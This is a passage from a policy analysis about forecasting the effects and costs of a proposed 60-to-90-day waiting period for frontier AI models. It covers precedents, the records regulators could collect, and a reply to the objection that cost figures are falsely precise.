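Anthropic's 14-day wait is the closest precedent. It can show whether a company can separate safety research from capability research in practice, and how often staff ask for exceptions. It is weak evidence about how a reluctant company would behave, because Anthropic chose both the wait and its length.

New York City's hiring law is more useful for that question, because employers decided for themselves whether it covered them and outsiders could not check. A company that decides for itself whether its new model is "significantly" more capable would have the same freedom. It could also release several improvements, each too small to trigger a wait. Nvidia's redesigned chips for China show how quickly a company can adapt a product to fall just outside a definition.

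Italy's ban on ChatGPT is one of the few measured cases of people suddenly losing an AI tool, but it dates from 2023 and programmers could get around it. Executive Order 14110 is useful for estimating how long a rule will last, because its reporting requirement started on time and disappeared a year later.

Other parts of the record are of little help. The ratios of predicted to actual cost for pollution rules concern equipment and staff time, while the main burden of a waiting period is lost time in a race. Parekh reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company could therefore lose its lead through a delay that costs it almost no money. The AI Act's cost per system is irrelevant for the same reason. The GDPR's effects on venture investment concern thousands of start-ups,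 not a handful of very large developers.

#### Data to collect from the first day

With so few companies, a statistical comparison between regulated and unregulated developers will probably never be convincing. Detailed records from each company would be more valuable, and the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could collect them. The most useful would be:

- the dates on which each model finished training, entered internal use and first contributed to capability research
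- the computing power and staff time spent on capability research and on safety research, before, during and after each wait
- each model's results on a fixed set of tests, so that others can judge whether it was "significantly" more capable
- every exception the company used, with the reason
- each safety problem that staff found during the wait, and whether they changed, delayed or abandoned the model because of it

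The last item comes closest to measuring the benefit. If companies find serious problems in the first 30 days and almost none afterwards, a 90-day wait is hard to justify on those grounds. But a problem found during the wait counts as a benefit only if the company would otherwise have missed it or found it too late. Evaluators should therefore start keeping the same records before the law applies.

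The agency could also use the range of 60 to 90 days to test what the extra month achieves, by randomly assigning some models a 60-day wait and others a 90-day wait. There might be only one or two dozen such models a year, too few to detect anything but a large difference, but the comparison would be fairer than one in which companies chose their own wait.

### The objection of false precision

A result such as €97 million looks more reliable than it is, because it comes from multiplying five guesses. Readers tend to remember the number and forget the assumptions, as happened with the Commission's 5% to 15%. They may also not notice what a formula leaves out, such as the quality management systems missing from the Commission's calculation, and estimating the other inputs carefully does not correct the omission.

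The best reply is that people who avoid numbers still make the same assumptions. Someone who calls the AI Act's costs "modest" or "crushing" is assuming roughly how many systems it covers and what each will cost, but nobody can check those assumptions. In the worked example, writing out the factors showed that counting AI systems would reduce the uncertainty more than a better estimate of any other input, which a verbal forecast could not have shown.

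This reply works only if the forecaster publishes the range and the inputs along with the result. The objection would be fair if the forecaster published only the €97 million. "€37 million to €405 million if the rules apply, and a 20% chance that they don't" is harder to quote, but readers are less likely to mistake it for a measurement. Even that range may be too narrow, since its limits are partly judgements and confident forecasters tend to be less accurate. The evidence does not yet support a cost estimate for the waiting period. Until companies have kept records for a year or two, a forecaster should leave that cost blank and give probabilities for dated events, such as enactment by the end of 2027.
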